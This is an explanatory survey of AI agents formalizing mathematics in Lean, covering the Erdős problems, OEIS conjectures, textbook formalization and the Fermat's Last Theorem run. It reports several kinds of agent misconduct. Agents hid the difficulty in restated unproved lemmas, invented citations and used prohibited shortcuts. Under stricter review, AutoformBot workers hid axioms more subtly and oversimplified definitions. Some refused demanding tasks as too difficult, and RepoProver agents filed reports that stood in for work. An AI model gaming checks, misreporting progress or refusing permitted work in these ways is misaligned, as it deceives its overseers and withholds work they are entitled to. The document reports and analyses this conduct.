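The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalog of more than 1,200 problems that Erdős and his collaborators posed. In early February 2026, Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of unsolved problems in Lean, included 353 statements of these problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per problem. Because they used the whole set, they could not select the easy problems, although the set itself favors problems that are easy to state in Lean.

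Agent D solved nine of the open problems, or 2.5%, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. Experts on the team then checked that each Lean statement matched the original question. Aarhus University, where one member of the team works, describes the system as "working autonomously over hours or days".

The nine results belong to seven of Bloom's numbered problems. Two of the results answer questions from 1970 about infinite sets in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. The second answer implies the first, but the agent worked on the questions separately and proved both. Two other results concern variants of the listed problem, one of which Erdős never posed.

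Some of the answers were also close to existing work and didn't need new theory. Several mathematicians had worked on the 1970 questions without settling them, so the agent found something experts had missed. But after the team published its solutions, it emerged that a small change to the construction in the original paper would have answered the questions. Problem 846, about points in the plane with no three on a line, follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales, and an internal OpenAI model solved it independently.

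The proof for problem 138 was hard to find but is short. The van der Waerden number *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* for which every coloring of the numbers 1 to *N* in red and blue contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of one color. Problem 138 is whether the difference *W*(*k* + 1) − *W*(*k*) grows without limit, and the agent proved that it does by showing that the difference is at least *k*. The proof starts with a coloring of the first *W*(*k*) − 1 numbers that has no *k* evenly spaced numbers of one color, and adds *k* more numbers one at a time. Each new number is colored red unless that would complete a red run of *k* + 1 evenly spaced numbers, in which case it is colored blue. This can fail only if a new number *n* would complete both a red run, with spacing *r*, and a blue run of the same length, with spacing *b*. Each run must include another added number besides *n*, so both spacings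 are less than *k*. Then *b* steps back from *n* along the red run and *r* steps back along the blue run lead to the same number, *n* − *rb*, which would have to be both red and blue.

### Erdős problem 125 and the meaning of "density"

Let *A* be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10. Let *B* be the same for base 4, beginning 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. The set *A* + *B* contains every sum of a number from *A* and a number from *B*. The question, open since 1996, is whether *A* + *B* has positive density.

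The density of a set measures what share of the whole numbers it contains. The share up to a number *N* is the count of members below *N*, divided by *N*. If this share approaches a single value as *N* grows, that value is the set's natural density. If it keeps fluctuating, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density and an upper density, which are the lowest and highest values the share keeps coming close to.

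At first agent D found a proof for a version that read "density" as natural density. A set can lack a positive natural density because its share of the first n integers doesn't converge as n grows, so a negative answer to that version might reveal little about how large the set is. The corrected version used lower density, and the agent solved that too. On problem 741(i), the agent disproved the natural-density version, Bloom observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent then proved the corrected statement. In both cases the first proof was valid but addressed a misreading of the question.

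For problem 125, the corrected theorem has the form `answer ↔ 0 < lower density of A + B`, with the answer left blank. The agent has to fill in True or False and prove the equivalence. It chose False, meaning that the lower density is zero.

The proof relies on powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Suppose 3ᵏ is slightly smaller than 4ᵐ. Any *a* in *A* splits into high digits and low digits as *a* = 3ᵏ*a*′ + *r*. Here *a*′ is also in *A*, and the remainder *r* is at most (3ᵏ − 1)/2, because its digits are all 0 or 1. In the same way, any *b* in *B* is 4ᵐ*b*′ + *s*, with *b*′ in *B* and *s* at most (4ᵐ − 1)/3. Adding the two gives

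*a* + *b* = 3ᵏ(*a*′ + *b*′) + *e*, where *e* = (4ᵐ − 3ᵏ)*b*′ + *r* + *s*.

So every member of *A* + *B* below 3ᵏ*N* comes from a smaller member, *a*′ + *b*′, below *N*, plus an extra term *e*. This limits the share of members because *e* cannot take all 3ᵏ values from 0 to 3ᵏ − 1. Here *r* is at most about half of 3ᵏ and *s* at most about a third of 4ᵐ, so if 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are close enough, *r* + *s* is at most about five sixths of 3ᵏ and the rest of *e* is small. The share of members below 3ᵏ*N* is therefore at most a fixed fraction of the share below *N*, and the agent's proof uses 0.99 for this fraction.

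For the powers 243 and 256 with *N* = 2, the largest possible *e* is 26 + 121 + 85 = 232, so *e* has at most 233 possible values and the factor is 233/243, or about 0.96. At *N* = 3 the bound exceeds 1, so the proof needs a closer pair of powers. A standard theorem guarantees pairs as close as required, because log 4 / log 3 is irrational. Repeating the step at larger scales multiplies the share by at most 0.99 each time, so the share tends to zero along those scales and the lower density is zero. The upper density is still unknown, so *A* + *B* has either density zero or no natural density.

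Tsoukalas and colleagues give an example of an episode on this problem. After about five minutes of reasoning, the subagent set the answer to False and wrote an outline made of lemmas. AlphaProof proved the bounds on *A*, *B* and their sums, but not the lemma that contained the main argument. The subagent called this lemma "too monolithic" and split it into one lemma on the existence of nearly equal powers and another on what happens at those scales. After four more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes. The logged steps add up to about 20 minutes, so a search that lasts for days can consist of many short sessions.

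### OEIS conjectures

The team began with 2,649 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists conjectures alongside many of its sequences. They used Gemini to select 500 that it rated as interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof, and a Gemini-based agent wrote the Lean statements. A Lean upgrade made eight statements unusable, leaving 492.

The conjectures had no existing Lean statements, so the team needed a guard against wrong ones. Before working on a conjecture, agent D had to prove "test lemmas" stating that the Lean definition gives the correct first few terms of the sequence. One of the sequences counts the nonempty subsets of {1, ..., *n*} whose average is a whole number. For *n* = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. A definition that left out the word "nonempty" could give six, because dividing by zero gives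 zero in Lean, so the empty set would have a whole-number average. A test lemma for *n* = 3 would expose this mistake, but not a mistake in the conjecture about the sequence, so the team also reviewed the results by hand. It counted 44 proofs as correctly stated and new.

The team published the Lean statements, so others could rerun this trial. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures for the research group Epoch AI. The models had a shell, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. The average cost per solved conjecture was $10 for Opus 4.8, and the DeepMind team estimated roughly the same for its own system. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, neither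 a more complex agent loop nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers made a difference.

Differences in the models and problem statements complicate this comparison of harnesses. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adamczewski also used the statements without further review and expects some to be wrong, and wrong statements are usually easier to settle. DeepMind's 44 had passed a human check. Still, a threefold gap is large, and the elaborate search seems unnecessary for problems of this kind.

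The conjectures were probably not very hard. For 47% of them, the OEIS entry lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Many may have been open mainly because few people had tried to prove them.

### Work with mathematicians

The team also gave agent D to researchers. In optimization, people fixed the general form of an algorithm and let the agent change its step-size schedule. The agent searched for a schedule and a convergence proof together, and found a new schedule with a faster guaranteed convergence rate than before. In algebraic geometry, it solved two of four open problems, one of which had been open for about fifteen years.

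A problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green needed more human help. It asks whether two spaces of functions on a group are the same. The agent solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the question was about complex-valued ones, and the agent could not immediately settle that version. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements. The team wrote it up as a Lean statement, and the agent's main contribution was to prove that the counterexample works.

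### Did the extra machinery help?

The team chose agent D for the main runs because simpler loops were doing poorly on competition problems when the work was planned. The team later tested all four agents on the nine Erdős problems that D had solved.

| Agent | AlphaProof | Shared pool | Runs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 100, with one subagent each |
| B | yes | no | 100, with one subagent each |
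| C | no | yes | 10, with ten subagents each |
| D | yes | yes | 10, with ten subagents each |

The subagents of A and B never communicate, so the researchers could simulate larger teams of subagents by grouping separate runs. A group counted as successful if any of its runs found a proof. Its cost was the total that all its runs had spent up to the first proof.

Agent A solved all nine problems. Agent D was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other six problems in the main comparison. Agents A and B performed about equally on four of those six, and B was more efficient on the other two. Costs varied widely between runs of the same agent on the same problem. The figures for B and D also leave out the cost of AlphaProof, about $60 per problem, but according to Tsoukalas and colleagues, including it would not change the outcome beyond the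 margin of error.

AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, even with about 64 hours on one of Google's specialized chips for each problem. The basic agent also solved none when it ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and adding AlphaProof to the 3.0 Flash version did not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only component that every successful agent had. The shared pool seems useful mainly for coordinating parallel work. With a single subagent that drew its starting points from the pool, the full system did worse than the basic agent.

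The comparison included only the nine problems that agent D had already solved, so agent A could match D's results but not exceed them. It therefore can't show whether A can solve Erdős problems that D cannot, or how many of the 353 problems A would have solved. Nobody knows in advance whether a hundred attempts at a new problem will be worth the money. The reported costs cover only successful searches and exclude the cost of running D on the other 344 problems, which Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge was a significant investment.

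In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested another simple agent, also called h1 and built at Meta, on six of the same problems with the same Gemini model. Like a subagent of A, h1 keeps one line of work going, but it also has tools for searching Mathlib. On five of the problems, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success. Agent D succeeded 76% of the time at $317, and three attempts by agent A reached 75.4% at $191. D kept its advantage on problem 125, where Lean timed out in all sixteen h1 attempts.

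These were still problems that D had solved first. Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight, including another variant of problem 138. These targets were not selected based on D's earlier successes, but h1 used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and there is no matching run of agent D. So the evidence for simple loops is good on the easier open problems. On the hardest ones it consists of two cases, and D remains ahead of h1 on problem 125.

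### What went wrong on the unsolved problems

To see why agent D failed on most problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of the failures. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one lemma, which restated the theorem in a slightly different form and had `sorry` for a proof. The rest of the sketch could then look nearly finished. The agent kept doing this even after the team added an explicit instruction not to. FormalFlow's agents had done much the same.

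In other sketches, the gaps were lemmas that the agent described as established results from the literature. When team members checked, they found the agent had made the results up.

The raters ranked these sketches highest, even though leaving the main idea unproved is unacceptable under their instructions. Perhaps the pool contained no better ones. A high rating was therefore weak evidence that a proof was close. None of these sketches could have passed as a finished proof, because the final check, with a tool called SafeVerify, rejects any remaining `sorry`. In a prose proof, by contrast, a reader could easily have missed an invented citation.

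The agent can still make progress after restating the theorem as a lemma. In the episode on problem 125, the lemma that AlphaProof could not prove only restated the theorem's claim that the lower density is zero. The agent made progress by splitting this lemma into smaller claims about powers of 3 and 4. On the unsolved problems, it had not found a split that worked when it reached the limit of 3,000 episodes.

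## A graduate textbook formalized by 30,000 agents

The problems that DeepMind gave AlphaProof Nexus needed new ideas, but each fit in a single Lean file. A textbook already contains the proofs, but there are hundreds of them, and they share definitions that have to work in every chapter. In March 2026, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published a Lean version of a 500-page graduate textbook. Some 30,000 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written the Lean code in a week.

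### One agent with one prompt

A few months earlier, a single agent had formalized much of a topology textbook by James Munkres. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a setup that almost anyone could copy. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the proofs for Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant. Whenever the terminal had not changed for a minute, a script entered the same prompt, instructing the agent to read a file of rules and keep working for as long as possible. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks, during which the agent wrote about 130,000 lines.

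Those two weeks used about $100 of a monthly subscription. A tool that prices each model call separately estimated the cost of three days of the work at nearly $900, so the subscription price understates the real cost.

The rules file was in its 14th version by January, and much of it was written in response to earlier problems. One rule forbids throwing away useful work, because the agent had once lost 9,000 lines by going back to an old backup. Another bans jumping around looking for easy theorems. On New Year's Eve, Urban told the agent to finish Urysohn's lemma and do nothing else, but it began trying tricks that the rules prohibit, and he had to tell it that the rules still applied.

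The agent had the most trouble with the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from a closed set to the whole space. The proof builds the extension as an infinite sum and needs facts about limits of functions, which Munkres covers eight sections later. Without these facts, the agent wrote out the first 12 terms of the sum individually. The proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours, though no finite number of terms could have completed it. The agent then moved the material on limits to an earlier place in the file. The finished proof has 10,369 lines, about 6,000 of which contribute nothing.

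*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a follow-up project in a better-known proof assistant. The project covered all 39 sections of the textbook in 24 days of work and left no gaps. About 83% of the interaction with the agent was automatic. People stepped in mainly to correct the agent's bad habits, such as picking easy goals.

### Gauss and its human blueprints

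In September 2025, Gauss, an agent from the start-up Math, Inc., formalized the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Math, Inc. says the formalization is about 25,000 lines long and credits "targeted human scaffolding" for part of it. Poiroux (2025), answering questions for the company in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, described this help. People wrote the blueprint and checked the most important Lean statements. When Gauss could not prove a lemma, it reported why, and a mathematician added intermediate steps. Gauss also mistranslated some lemmas, and because the wrong versions were often unprovable, it needed help to get past them.

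Gauss's next big project also started from human work. The sphere packing problem asks how densely identical balls can fill a space, and Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing her proof in Lean in March 2024. Their team wrote the definitions, the main statement, a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. In February 2026, Gauss proved everything that remained in five days, bringing the project to 80,000 lines. The human team had expected the remaining work to take another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

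Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. "We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Poiroux said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. But the eight-dimensional formalization already existed, and the two proofs use similar techniques, so it is hard to tell how much Gauss had to work out from scratch.

Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate the proof than to clean it up. Gauss had written some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines and proved trivialities such as 4 = 2 + 2. This was a drawback for a team that wanted to build a library other people could use. Math, Inc. has not disclosed how much computing Gauss used, so Gauss is a poor case for measuring autonomy. Meta, by contrast, published the code of its system, RepoProver, and statistics on every type of session.

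### How RepoProver works

Gloeckle and colleagues chose Darij Grinberg's introduction to algebraic combinatorics, a field that uses algebra to count and compare finite structures such as partitions and tilings. Mathlib has the background for the book but not most of its results, and the book includes proofs of nearly everything it states. A language model picked 340 theorems and definitions as targets. According to *RepoProver*, the documentation published with the code, before a run people have to prepare the text of each chapter, the list of targets, a contents file and an empty folder for reporting problems.

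A sketcher agent writes all of a chapter's definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A prover agent then tries to prove one of these theorems. If the statement is wrong or a lemma is missing, the prover can fix the problem itself or report it.

Each agent works on its own branch, a separate copy of the repository, and submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the main version. Two reviewer agents judge every pull request. The mathematical reviewer compares the Lean statements with the book, and the engineering reviewer checks things such as naming and documentation. A rejection from either reviewer is final. If either asks for corrections, the change goes back to the agent that wrote it, up to ten times. Approved changes wait in a merge queue. The harness combines each one with the latest main version, builds the result, and accepts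 the change only if the build succeeds, so the main version always compiles.

At first, provers did all the work after the sketching stage. This was too rigid, because some problems affected several files and each prover worked on only one. The team therefore added an issue tracker, which was a folder of short text files describing tasks. Each maintainer agent took one issue and was told to "make progress" on it in whatever way it could. Some maintainers reorganized as many as 14 files. No agent was in charge of an overall plan, but three less common roles looked after the whole project: scan agents looked for problems such as duplicated code, triage agents marked issues that were already resolved, and progress agents kept track of the targets.

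The agents could run only a short list of shell commands and write only to their own branches. They had no internet access, which kept them from copying existing formalizations. Agents could not launch other agents directly, but any agent could file an issue, and the harness would then launch a maintainer to work on it, so the agents had some influence over what the system did next.

### What the week produced and what it cost

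The agents formalized and proved all 340 targets in about 130,000 lines of Lean. This took 30,046 sessions, which averaged 55 turns. Provers averaged 50 turns, maintainers 126 and engineering reviewers 13. Most changes were about a hundred lines long, and none exceeded a few hundred.

The model wrote 561 million tokens and read 83 billion. It read so much because it goes through the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds *m* tokens, a conversation of *T* turns contains *mT* tokens, but the model reads

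*m*(1 + 2 + ... + *T*) = *mT*(*T* + 1)/2

Over 55 turns, the model therefore reads each token 28 times on average. At full price, the run would have cost $430,000. AI companies charge about a tenth as much for text that the model has recently read, but the logs didn't record how often this discount applied. The team estimated its effect by treating all sessions as equally long, which gave a total of about $100,000, or $300 per target. The team believes human experts would have cost at least as much. Urban's agent wrote as many lines for far less money, but it worked on easier material and left gaps to fill.

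Only 3,490 of the sessions, about one in nine, led to a merged change.

| How the session ended | Sessions | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Change merged | 3,490 | 20% |
| Change approved but never merged | 589 | 2% |
| Limit on revisions reached | 976 | 8% |
| Limit on turns reached | 11 | under 1% |
| No change submitted | 14,192 | 9% |
| No change submitted, agent reported being blocked | 4,668 | 10% |
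| Aborted | 6,120 | 52% |

These figures understate the agents' success. Reviewers never submit changes, so their 13,602 sessions probably make up most of the 14,192 in the fifth row. Of the 16,444 sessions run by other agents, 21% ended in a merge.

Aborted sessions were the largest source of waste, and the agents caused little of it. Eight machines shared a network drive that was too slow for the load, so copying files and building the project often timed out. The team also lost some unfinished sessions each time it restarted the system. Gloeckle and colleagues think the same models could do the job for a third to a tenth of the cost with better supporting software.

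The merge queue was another bottleneck. It handled one change at a time, and by the time a change reached the front, it was often incompatible with the updated main version. The agent then had to revise its work and queue again. After several rounds, some agents gave up and filed an issue. The harness then launched more maintainers, whose changes made the queue longer.

The 4,668 blocked sessions occurred because the harness kept relaunching agents on tasks that were still blocked. Agents often noted, without being asked, which tasks depended on which others, but the harness did not use these notes. Later systems track dependencies in a graph, including Prove2Me, which planned the work in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

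### Three copies of one definition, and two wrong versions of another

An *N*-partition is a list of *N* whole numbers in which no number is larger than the one before it, such as (4, 2, 2, 0). Agents working on three different chapters each wrote their own definition of it. All three were correct, but Lean treats them as different types, so a theorem about one does not apply to the others. When agents noticed, they wrote a shared definition to replace all three. Two chapters switched to it. But 8,000 lines of the third already depended on its own version, so that chapter kept it, and an agent proved it equivalent to the shared one.

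Human programmers make the same mess, and this one did little harm beyond adding some extra code. The problems with the Bender–Knuth involution were more serious. It works on semistandard tableaux, which are left-aligned rows of numbers that never decrease from left to right and strictly increase down each column. For a chosen number *k*, the involution changes some *k*'s into (*k* + 1)'s or the reverse, so that the counts of the two numbers swap. Mathematicians use it to prove that certain polynomials stay the same when their variables are swapped.

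Take *k* = 1 and this tableau:

```text
1 1 2 2
2
```

The 1 in the first column has a 2 directly below it. The two numbers are matched, and the involution leaves them alone, since changing either one would put two equal numbers in the same column. The rest of the top row is 1 2 2, with one free 1 and two free 2's. To reverse these counts, the involution changes the leftmost 2 into a 1:

```text
1 1 1 2
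2
```

The tableau had two 1's and three 2's, and now it has three 1's and two 2's. Applying the involution again brings back the original.

Grinberg's book takes five pages to define this map and show that its output is always a valid tableau. The agents defined it twice, for two different proofs, and got it wrong both times. One version left out matching. The other accounted for matching but changed the rightmost 2 when there were too many. In the example, this gives a top row of 1 1 2 1, which is out of order. The two versions also weren't equivalent, because one worked on whole rows and the other could stop partway along a row.

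Some lemmas were true even with the wrong definitions, and provers proved them. When lemmas were false, provers left comments, filed issues and even gave counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem to the definition and proposed a fix. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their own instructions made this worse. The prompts pushed provers to make progress on proofs, and the reviewers resisted changes that would break working code, while replacing the definition would have broken every proof that relied on it.

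### Work nobody wanted, and reports instead of work

The agents also proved results they had been told to leave alone. The book mentions some theorems without proving them, such as Kasteleyn's formula for the number of ways to cover a rectangle with dominoes. Once an agent had stated the formula in Lean with a `sorry`, and nobody had marked it as a cited result, it looked like any other gap. Provers tried to fill it, filed issues about what was missing, and began to develop a whole theory that the formula depends on. Because the book gave no proof to translate, they had to find one, which is usually much harder, and this work took resources away from the targets.

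The opposite problem appeared when the team tightened the rules and required agents to document what was blocking them and what should happen next. Some agents became what the paper calls "LLM bureaucrats" and used the issue tracker to explain why their work had to wait for some distant issue. Under looser rules, agents took more initiative but also produced more duplicated code and clashing conventions. The team advises giving agents more freedom early in a project and tightening the rules toward the end.

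### What people did during the run

| What people did | How much direction it gave |
|---|---|
| Chose the book, prepared its chapters and had a model pick the targets | It set the goal, and the book supplied most of the proofs |
| Restarted the system and fixed bugs, mainly timeouts | None on the mathematics or the order of work |
| Tuned settings, such as how many agents ran in parallel | Little |
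| Added types of agent and clarified their roles and the review policies | A good deal, since it changed who could work on what |
| Changed the prompts, which at one point set off a cleanup of unneeded code | A good deal, since it changed what the agents worked on |
| Paused the run a few times and launched separate agents to report on the remaining targets | The most, since the reports set the priorities for the next stage |
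| Spot-checked key definitions and statements | It tested the result more than it steered the work |

The reports in the sixth row served the purpose intended for the scan and progress agents, which had vague instructions to look for problems and did not investigate deeply enough to find ones like the wrong definitions. The new agents examined each remaining target, the gaps it depended on and the strategy for its proof, and people told them to look further when something seemed off. They then filed issues and wrote a summary from which the main system resumed. After one such intervention, the share of successful sessions rose.

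Gloeckle and colleagues call their own input "negligible". They deliberately did not study the proofs, and only ranked the agents' observations and asked for more detail. That description seems fair for the mathematics, but it understates the management, because people noticed when the project was stuck and decided how to get it moving again. Rammal and colleagues, most of whom had worked on RepoProver, later wrote that it had formalized the book "without human intervention", which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

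### An outside audit

The reviewers were the only check on most of the Lean statements, and they ran on the same model as the agents that wrote them. In an independent test, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*) had a language model compare about 1,400 statements from the book with their Lean versions. The model judged that 18% of the Lean versions did not capture the original. In a second test, one model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and a different model compared the translation with the original. The figure in this test was 19%.

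The totals are close, but the tests gave the same verdict on only 78% of the statements. Flagging statements at random at the same rates would produce about 70% agreement, so the verdicts on individual statements are not very reliable. Two of the researchers checked 20 verdicts by hand and agreed with 18, but those verdicts were on the group's own formalization of a different book, not on RepoProver's. In both disagreements, the model had wrongly flagged a Lean statement. The 18% is therefore a rough estimate and may be too high. It also covers many statements besides the 340 targets, so it does not show how many of the targets are wrong.

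Still, the hand check found errors that no compiler would catch. In the group's own project, a theorem about *n* × *n* matrices had become seven theorems, one for each *n* from 1 to 7. Lean accepts all seven, but they don't prove the result for any larger *n*.

In the audit, only 4% of the 6,960 proofs in RepoProver's output could each be replaced by a single Mathlib theorem, so the agents were mostly not restating results already in the library.

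### Twenty-six more books

RepoProver's successor, AutoformBot, fixed several of these problems. Its scheduler starts a task only when everything the task depends on is finished. The merge queue now builds several changes together and, if the build fails, splits the batch to find the change that broke it. When a task fails, another agent works out why and writes a guide that the next worker has to read.

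By May 2026, Rammal and colleagues had run the system on 26 books for about a week each, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6. People sent at most a few messages of general advice a day. The system formalized 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71%, but finished none of the books. It formalized 99% of a course on real analysis, which Mathlib already covers well, and 40% of a course on Lie groups. These figures are not upper limits, because the team stopped work on a book when each further success became very expensive.

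The researchers tested the system on one small book with 39 targets, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. With the same number of tokens, the full system completed 77% of the targets, compared with 64% without the orchestrator's replanning, 57% without the analysis of failures, and 51% without the supervisor that evaluates targets after each merge. The choice of model mattered at least as much. In a separate comparison with a larger budget, the system completed 92% with Claude and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

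Some of the old problems came back in new forms. Workers kept trying a strategy that had already failed, or refused tasks that needed a lot of groundwork, arguing that they were too difficult. The orchestrator gave worse instructions as its conversation grew. Workers also cheated by hiding axioms deep in the code, or by replacing a complicated object such as a manifold with a much simpler definition, which then spread to every theorem that used it. Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but workers responded by hiding the axioms in subtler ways.

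## Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Grinberg's textbook proves nearly everything it states, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on decades of earlier papers. A complete formal version has to prove their results as well. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote such a version in eleven days.

The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and nobody published a correct proof for more than 350 years. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. According to Anthropic's announcement of 4 September 2026, a reviewer's question then exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to close, partly with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The 129-page proof came out in 1995.

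Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It has £1 million of public funding and runs from October 2024 to September 2029. Buzzard promised the funder only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, which the project would assume. In his slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he compares this to formalizing about 150 pages of papers by Wiles and Taylor, but not the papers they cite. He and several collaborators spent most of 2025 defining one space of functions and proving that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians have known this since the 1960s, so the project could have assumed it too, but Buzzard wanted some of the objects in the proof added to Mathlib.

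### The proof in outline

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* solve Fermat's equation for a prime exponent *p*. Then *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ) defines an elliptic curve with strange properties, known as a Frey curve. Wiles and Taylor showed that a large class of elliptic curves, which would include every Frey curve, are modular, meaning that each corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function from a different part of mathematics. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet, called level lowering, then turns the Frey curve's modular form into a much simpler one, of "level 2". No such form exists, so the solution can't exist either. The argument also needs two older results. A theorem by Barry Mazur rules out a degenerate case, and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem supplies the modular form from which Wiles's argument starts.

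Claude's agents followed a 1995 exposition of this argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor rather than the more modern proof that Buzzard's project uses. On his blog, Xena (*FLT*, 2026), Buzzard points out that the agents' version works only when *p* is at least 17. An earlier formalization by human mathematicians covers the smaller primes, because it proves the theorem for "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

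### Why the first attempts failed

The run grew out of a test by Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University. Several earlier attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Peng's Columbia lab adds that they duplicated work (DAPLab, 2026).

Code from the failed attempts still makes up about 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate. That is over 700,000 lines, about a third of the size of Mathlib. The agents could evidently write proofs that Lean accepted, but couldn't combine them into one project.

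The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group and other researchers designed for people and agents who don't know one another. Its main idea, described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is to keep a theorem's statement separate from its proofs. Each theorem has a "card" with a description in ordinary language, a list of imports and a Lean statement that ends in `sorry`. A proof is a separate file, which Prove2Me accepts only if it proves exactly the statement on the card and contains no `sorry` or new axiom. Nobody can edit a published card. If its statement is false, an agent can submit a disproof (a proof of the negation), and somebody has to post a corrected card.

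A proof can import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. For three statements *A*, *B* and *C*, a simplified sketch for the card "*A* implies *C*" could look like this:

```lean
import Theorems.step_one   -- A → B, still open
import Theorems.step_two   -- B → C, still open

theorem solution : A → C :=
  fun h => step_two (step_one h)
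```

The sketch has no gaps, but it depends on two open cards. An agent can now work on `step_one` without compiling, or even reading, the theorem above it. If `step_one` is too hard, the agent can write a sketch for it and create more cards. When somebody proves the last open card, Prove2Me marks `A → C` as proved. The cards and sketches form a dependency graph, with the final theorem at the top and the open cards at the bottom.

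In the failed attempts, the agents had to keep track of the project themselves. With the graph, an agent that has forgotten everything can look up the open cards and choose one. The graph also lets many agents work at once without interfering with each other.

Separating statements from proofs also avoids a great deal of recompiling. In an ordinary repository, Lean recompiles every file that depends on a changed file, even if only a proof has changed. This is partly why RepoProver's merge queue was slow. On Prove2Me, a new proof doesn't change the statement, so Lean doesn't have to recompile anything else.

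The third feature Anthropic credits is search, which lets agents look for a theorem by describing it in ordinary language. Prove2Me instructs them to search before posting a new card. This should prevent some of the duplication that left RepoProver with three definitions of an *N*-partition.

Chen and colleagues report a case in which the system handled a false statement well. One agent wrote a sketch that relied on an open lemma, and a second agent disproved the lemma. The first agent then posted a corrected version with the missing boundary condition, and that version completed the branch. RepoProver's agents had also found counterexamples to lemmas, but none of them corrected the definition at fault.

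### How much credit the platform deserves

DAPLab calls the Fermat result evidence that the environments agents work in matter as much as the models. It built the platform used in the successful run, Prove2Me, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes further and describes the platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic's announcement credits the switch to Prove2Me but does not present the attempts as a controlled comparison, and the successful run could also reuse code from the failed ones.

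The smaller projects on Prove2Me have the same problem. Six agents, running on two consumer subscriptions, formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days and wrote 151,000 lines. RepoProver needed 30,000 sessions for 130,000 lines. But an agent that works for days isn't comparable to a session, and the bandit project, which is newer, had much better models. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness in their cases. Still, the failed attempts broke down in the way a shared graph is meant to prevent, so it is reasonable to think the graph helped a lot.

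### The size of the run

The agents ran on an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. It has about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output. Dividing by the number of theorems gives

6,000,000,000 / 29,511 ≈ 200,000 output tokens per theorem

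13,000,000 / 29,511 ≈ 440 lines per theorem

The 200,000 tokens include the agents' reasoning, reviews, messages and failed proofs as well as Lean code. A card is also more than one small step, because the files contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas besides the 29,511 theorems, or 18 per card. The agents averaged about 11,000 tokens and 23 lines per theorem or lemma, and they completed nearly two cards a minute for eleven days.

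Anthropic gives the number of agents only as "dozens". If there were sixty, each would have written about 100 million tokens, far more than a language model can hold in its context. Each agent must therefore have worked through a long series of contexts, using notes, the graph or the code to carry on from one to the next. Individual stretches of work may not have been unusually long, even though the run lasted eleven days.

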